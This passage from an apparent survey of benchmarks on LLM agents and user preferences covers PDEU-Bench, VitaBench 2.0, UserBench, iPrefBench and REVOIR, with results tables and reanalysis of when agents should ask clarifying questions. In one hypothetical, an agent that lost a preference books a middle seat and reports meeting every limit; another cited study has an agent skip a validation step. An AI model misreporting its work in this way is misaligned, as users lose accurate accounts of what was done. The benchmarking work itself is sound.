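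The comparison also includes two baselines that ignore how important each limit is. The greedy method drops the limit whose removal leaves the fewest matching cars, but at least one. The solver-style method, based on work by Hao and colleagues, looks for any repair that produces a result. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B dropped the right limit when dropping any one limit would have worked.

| Method | Four limits | Two limits |
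|---|---|---|
| Random choice, for comparison | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Greedy | 12.5% | 48.8% |
| Solver-style | 10.0% | 22.0% |
| Pairwise ranking | 12.5% | 48.8% |
| Local weighting | 55.0% | 63.4% |
| Global weighting | 40.0% | 65.9% |

The solver-style method recommended a car every time but usually dropped the wrong limit. Some scores were below those of random choice, partly because the agent missed a limit during the conversation, found a car that met the others and never noticed the conflict.

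With four limits, local weighting did much better than chance. With two limits, the test had only about 40 requests, and neither weighting method was clearly better than a coin toss. The advantage of local weighting also depended on the model. With Gemma-2-9B and four limits, local weighting chose correctly 25.0% of the time, compared with 42.5% for global weighting.

After dropping a limit, the agent still has to choose a car, and this choice also depends on how important the remaining limits are. Local weighting had a clearer advantage at this step with Qwen3-8B, which picked the right car for 47.5% of the four-limit requests, compared with 25.0% under global weighting.

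Training Qwen3-8B on similar requests raised its rate of dropping the right limit from 44% to 52% with local weighting and from 40% to 56% with global weighting. The test set had only about 25 requests, so these gains amount to two and four more correct choices.

The buyers' descriptions were also written to reflect their priorities, though a real request may reveal much less. If the Boston passenger mentions that the dog is seeing a specialist in Chicago, the agent can rule out leaving the dog at home. But that detail doesn't show whether the passenger would rather pay $40 more or stay until Monday.

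## Keeping preferences through a long task, and asking about them

If the 4:40 flight sells out while the Boston passenger is deciding, only the 7:20, with its middle seats, is left within the $80 limit. An agent that still has the aisle preference in its plan can tell the passenger about the middle seat before booking, while one that has lost the preference will book the 7:20 and report that it met every limit. Most of the benchmarks described so far score only the final result or the tool calls, so they can't show when an agent lost a preference.

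Lai and colleagues score each stage separately in PDEU-Bench, from September 2026. It has 214 tasks and 94 tools in 12 areas of daily life. Each simulated user has 15 to 25 short past conversations, which reveal preferences only indirectly, and the new request doesn't mention them. The agent has to write a plan before its first tool call and update the plan after every call, including failed ones. A judge model then applies three rules:

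- The first plan passes if it covers every relevant preference and violates none.
- The tool calls pass if every call has the right preferences in its arguments.
- The revisions pass if every update keeps the preferences that still apply and carries them into the next actions.

The judge also checks the quality of the first plan and the revisions, including whether the steps are feasible and in a sensible order. Joint accuracy is the share of tasks that pass on both preferences and quality. The table gives averages for 15 models.

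| Stage | Preference accuracy | Plan quality | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 51.5% | 48.1% | 31.9% |
| Tool calls | 77.5% | Not scored | Not scored |
| Revisions | 18.8% | 10.1% | 7.0% |

### Why good calls don't make a good plan

The tool-call score covers only the calls the agent makes. Suppose the airline has a separate tool for choosing seats. If the agent's plan leaves out that step, none of its calls contains the wrong seat, so the agent can pass on tool calls even though the passenger ends up in 22B.

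Revisions are also hard to pass because one bad update fails the whole task. But one bad tool call also fails it, and the agent makes one update per call. If a task had ten calls and each result were independent, the averages would mean that 97.5% of calls and about 85% of updates were right, making an update about six times as likely as a call to be wrong. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since an update has to preserve every preference that still applies, while many calls involve none.

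Models also have trouble revising plans in general. Four annotators sorted the errors in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failed tasks. At the revision stage, they found forgotten goals in 86.0% of these tasks and faulty logic in 93.5%. A model that makes such errors when it revises a plan will probably lose preferences too. Even GPT-5.6-terra, the best model overall, included the preferences in 79% of its first plans but kept them through every revision in only 34% of tasks.

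### Six methods that improved the first plan

Lai and colleagues tested six additions on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The baseline prompt contained the user's full history. The reminder and retrieval worked much as they did on APOLLO, except that the reminder appeared before every stage. The other four built on retrieval or a stored profile:

- PAG adds a profile of the user to the retrieved conversations.
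- MemoryBank adds summaries of past conversations to the material that the scaffold searches.
- PersonaAgent adds outside knowledge about the task to PAG.
- Agentic Memory has the model maintain a profile and update it after every plan, call and revision.

The table gives joint accuracy for the first plan and preference accuracy for the other two stages.

| Method | Gemini, first plan | Gemini, calls | Gemini, revisions | DeepSeek, first plan | DeepSeek, calls | DeepSeek, revisions |
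|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.1% | 90.7% | 18.5% | 17.8% | 93.5% | 6.2% |
| Reminder | 7.5% | 69.9% | 16.4% | 30.1% | 63.0% | 32.9% |
| Retrieval | 13.7% | 75.3% | 21.2% | 34.2% | 92.6% | 24.0% |
| PAG | 29.5% | 69.2% | 20.5% | 30.8% | 87.3% | 19.2% |
| MemoryBank | 26.0% | 71.3% | 37.0% | 39.0% | 92.4% | 14.4% |
| PersonaAgent | 42.7% | 82.9% | 47.3% | 46.6% | 83.7% | 13.7% |
| Agentic Memory | 39.0% | 70.5% | 52.1% | 28.8% | 86.9% | 13.7% |

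Every method improved the first plan and lowered the score for tool calls. This may be because a better plan contains more steps that depend on preferences, which gives the agent more chances to get one wrong. The added text could also lead the model to apply preferences where they don't belong. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines this problem, for example when a user's dislike of waiting leads an agent to skip a validation step. Lost information is a weaker explanation, because the reminder left the full history in the prompt and still had the lowest tool-call score for DeepSeek.

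The drop for Gemini may not be real, though. Annotators found a tool call that conflicted with a preference in 32.6% of its failed baseline tasks. Only 4.1% of first plans passed both checks, so at least 95.9% of the tasks count as failures, and about 31% of all tasks must have contained such a call. That would put the baseline at 69% or lower instead of the judge's 90.7%, and none of the six methods would have made the calls worse. Stricter annotators could explain the 22-point gap, but at the revision stage the same calculation differs from the judge's score by only about 6 points.

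The baseline may also cover a different set of tasks, because 90.7% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 146 hard tasks, while Gemini's other baseline scores all do. Out of 146 tasks, the reminder raised the number of good first plans from 6 to 11. Even if the agent kept all six good plans and added five more, that change is too small to rule out chance.

Both models are small, and a single model judged every stage. A reminder may also lead an agent to name the user's preferences in its plan, which could make the judge more likely to pass that plan. A better test would give the agent the same plan with and without each method and compare only the calls that both versions make.

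### Preferences that change over time

The user's preferences stay the same in PDEU-Bench while the plan has to change, but in *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) the preferences change over time. *VitaBench 2.0* follows 56 simulated users through an average of about 15 tasks each, in the same service areas as the original VitaBench. New conversations and activity logs arrive between tasks, and about a fifth of the activity is misleading, such as an order placed for someone else. The average user gains 36 preferences, drops 7.5 and modifies 4.8. For example, one user who likes fruit tea later says that only watermelon still tastes refreshing.

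The agents used the full record, a summary memory or a retrieval memory. The summary was a description of the user, up to about 4,000 tokens long, which the model rewrote whenever new records arrived. The retrieval memory returned up to eight passages that resembled the request, which the scaffold supplied. The table gives pass^4 and the average success rate over four runs.

| Model | Full record, average | Summary, average | Retrieval, average | Full record, pass^4 | Summary, pass^4 | Retrieval, pass^4 |
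|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% | 33.7% | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% | 29.5% | 25.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% | 23.6% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0% | 23.1% | 20.5% | 1.9% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

Retrieving from memory lowered the average score in 17 of 27 set-ups, but using a summary as the memory raised it in 14, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that most models did worse with a memory holds only for retrieval. The six set-ups that scored best with the full record all did worse with either memory, while the weakest models gained from both.

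The summary had a higher average than retrieval in 23 of the 27 set-ups, but retrieval had a higher pass^4 in 25. This is probably because the model writes a slightly different summary on each run, whereas the same search returns the same passages. An airline that cares most about consistency might therefore prefer retrieval, even though it solves slightly fewer tasks on average.

In one example, retrieval missed part of what a user wanted. She asked for a Cantonese sweet soup, and her record showed that she liked durian and preferred delivery from shops rated at least 4.3. Two shops sold the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 and the other 4.0. With the full record or the summary, the agent ordered from the shop rated 5.0. With retrieval, it found her taste for durian but not her minimum rating, and it ordered from the shop rated 4.0 without checking. The search also returned an old order for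 spicy food, which she had since given up. Over this user's 20 tasks, the summary scored 18 points higher than retrieval, compared with a 2.4-point gap for Claude Opus 4.6 across all users.

The agents still failed nearly half the tasks when they were given each user's true preferences. Having the preferences raised the average for the Claude models from 46.0% to 51.2%, and for the DeepSeek models from 44.1% to 52.7%.

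*iPrefBench* includes a similar change of habit. A user who used to run in the mornings but has cycled for the past month asks the agent to record "my usual morning workout", and the agent starts recording a run. Counting past choices would lead to the same mistake unless recent ones were given more weight. *HorizonBench* (2026) covers a harder case, in which an event implies a new preference before the user states it. For example, a passenger who has always chosen a window seat may want an aisle seat when they mention a knee operation.

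### Users who reveal what they want gradually

Some preferences aren't in any record, so the agent has to ask. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated travelers who at first give only the basic facts of a trip. A traveler always reveals preferences indirectly, either when the agent asks about the relevant part of the trip or after several turns without progress. Someone who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is packed and they want to spend little time in transit.

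None of the 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, drew out more than 26.3% of the preferences by asking. On average, the option they chose for each part of the trip met all of the traveler's preferences about 22% of the time. Each part had about 18 options, of which three or four were correct and five were irrelevant. An agent that chose at random from the relevant ones would be right 23% to 29% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because some of their searches failed.

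Asking more didn't always lead to better choices. Claude 4 Sonnet learned 34.3% of the preferences, including those that travelers volunteered, and GPT-4o learned 27.3%, but GPT-4o scored 32.9 out of 100, slightly above Claude's 30.7. When agents could suggest several options and were scored on the best one, GPT-4o's score rose to 71.0, although it learned only 15.1% of the preferences. Like pass@k, this measure rewards repeated guesses. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, because agents often repeated themselves or went off topic.

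### Knowing when to ask

An agent that asks about everything is also unhelpful, especially if the answer is already in the user's history. Researchers at Apple and Ohio State University designed *iPrefBench*, released in October 2026, to test whether agents infer the details they can and ask about the rest. It has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone whose 26 apps contain 3,051 past events from one invented user's life. Each missing detail either can be inferred from this history or is known only to the user. When the user asks for a table at "my usual restaurant", the agent can infer the restaurant but has to ask about the time and the number of guests.

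The table's first three columns show the percentages of tasks each agent got completely right, required actions it completed, and inferable details it got right. The next two show the percentage of ask-only details it got right and the percentage it asked about. The last shows the percentage of its information requests that were necessary.

| Agent | Tasks | Actions | Inferable details | Ask-only details, right | Ask-only details, asked about | Necessary requests |
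|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | 53.8 | 82.0 | 73.9 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking first | 35.4 | 76.6 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 60.9 |

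Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the actions but got fewer than half of the tasks completely right. The agents' questions were clear when they asked them, so the main problem was deciding whether to ask. Sometimes an agent didn't notice that a detail was unspecified, as in the earlier example of the default travel dates. At other times it noticed but guessed. When asked to book a ride "with friends", one agent assumed a group of at most four, but there were five. Qwen often considered in its reasoning whether to ask, then guessed.

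A longer history made this worse. As Qwen received more of the user's past activity, it asked fewer unnecessary questions, but the share of ask-only details it asked about also fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. More memory can therefore lead an agent to assume when it should ask. The agents responded better to visible obstacles and asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable. So an airline agent may be more likely to consult the Boston passenger after the 4:40 sells out than when it first chooses a seat.

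In the "asking first" versions, the agent had to look for gaps in the request and ask about them before starting. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 113 details the agent could learn only by asking, so we can estimate how much more the user had to answer. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 48 requests for information to 226, and 67 of the 178 extra requests were necessary. It got 19 more tasks completely right, so the user had to give about nine more answers for each additional success. For Qwen, the number was about eight.

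Asking a user for nine short answers is reasonable if it prevents a flight on the wrong day, but probably not if it only prevents a mislabeled workout. A real user may not answer every question as patiently as the simulated one does. The designers also chose ask-only values that differ from the apps' defaults where possible, so guessing works less well here than it would in ordinary use.

### The cost of a question and the cost of a wrong guess

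A simple rule captures the choice. Let q be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost to the user of answering a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

(1 − q) × L > c

Suppose the airline's agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the passenger wants an aisle seat. If getting the wrong seat is as bad for the passenger as losing $30, and answering a question is as bad as losing $1, the agent should ask, because the expected loss from guessing is $6. If the passenger can easily switch seats afterwards, so that a wrong guess is only as bad as losing $2, the expected loss falls to $0.40. The agent should then book the aisle seat and tell the passenger which seat it chose.

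Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn this comparison into a scaffold called REVOIR:

1. A model lists several things the user might want and gives each a weight.
2. It proposes actions and scores each one against every possibility on the list.
3. It proposes questions, simulates the user's answers and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them.
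4. It asks only if this benefit, minus the cost of the question, is greater than the value of acting now. If the user can correct a mistake later, the value of acting includes that chance.

On household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked. When simulated users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often acted without asking first. ReAct agents built on reasoning models did not adapt this way, and they generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

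But the rule depends on the agent's estimates. An agent that doesn't identify the travel dates as open won't list other dates, so the rule gives it no reason to ask. Someone also has to set the penalty for asking a question.

An agent can be very uncertain about something that doesn't affect its decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) therefore uses a solver to check whether the answer to a question would change the best plan. For example, if the only flight within the passenger's budget has nothing but middle seats, the agent should ask whether a middle seat is acceptable instead of asking "aisle or window?"

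Waiting too long to ask also makes the answer less useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, left information out of requests and supplied it at different points in the task. The table gives pass@3 on MCP-Atlas, one of their benchmarks, when the request left out the goal or the source of the data.

| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
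|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task, while information about the data source stays useful until about halfway. The table doesn't clearly support that contrast. An agent that learned the goal at the 30% point recovered a quarter of what it had lost by not knowing it from the start, while one that learned the data source at that point recovered only an eighth. Some of these results also come from very few tasks. It is safer to conclude that agents should ask about both early.

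In a separate test of 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first one came on average 43% of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some users also mind questions more than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrefIx* that an agent can complete a task correctly and still frustrate the user by asking for too many confirmations. Agents that took account of how users like to interact scored 7.6% higher on user experience. The airline's agent already has to ask for a yes before changing a ticket, so it can name the seat in the same message instead of asking a separate question.

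How often a user wants the agent to check with them can change too. *Why Bother Me Again?*, by Li and colleagues, includes five events per user in which the user revises such a preference because of the consequences of something the agent did. For example, a passenger who used to let the agent choose a seat may want to approve the choice after an unpleasant flight in seat 22B.
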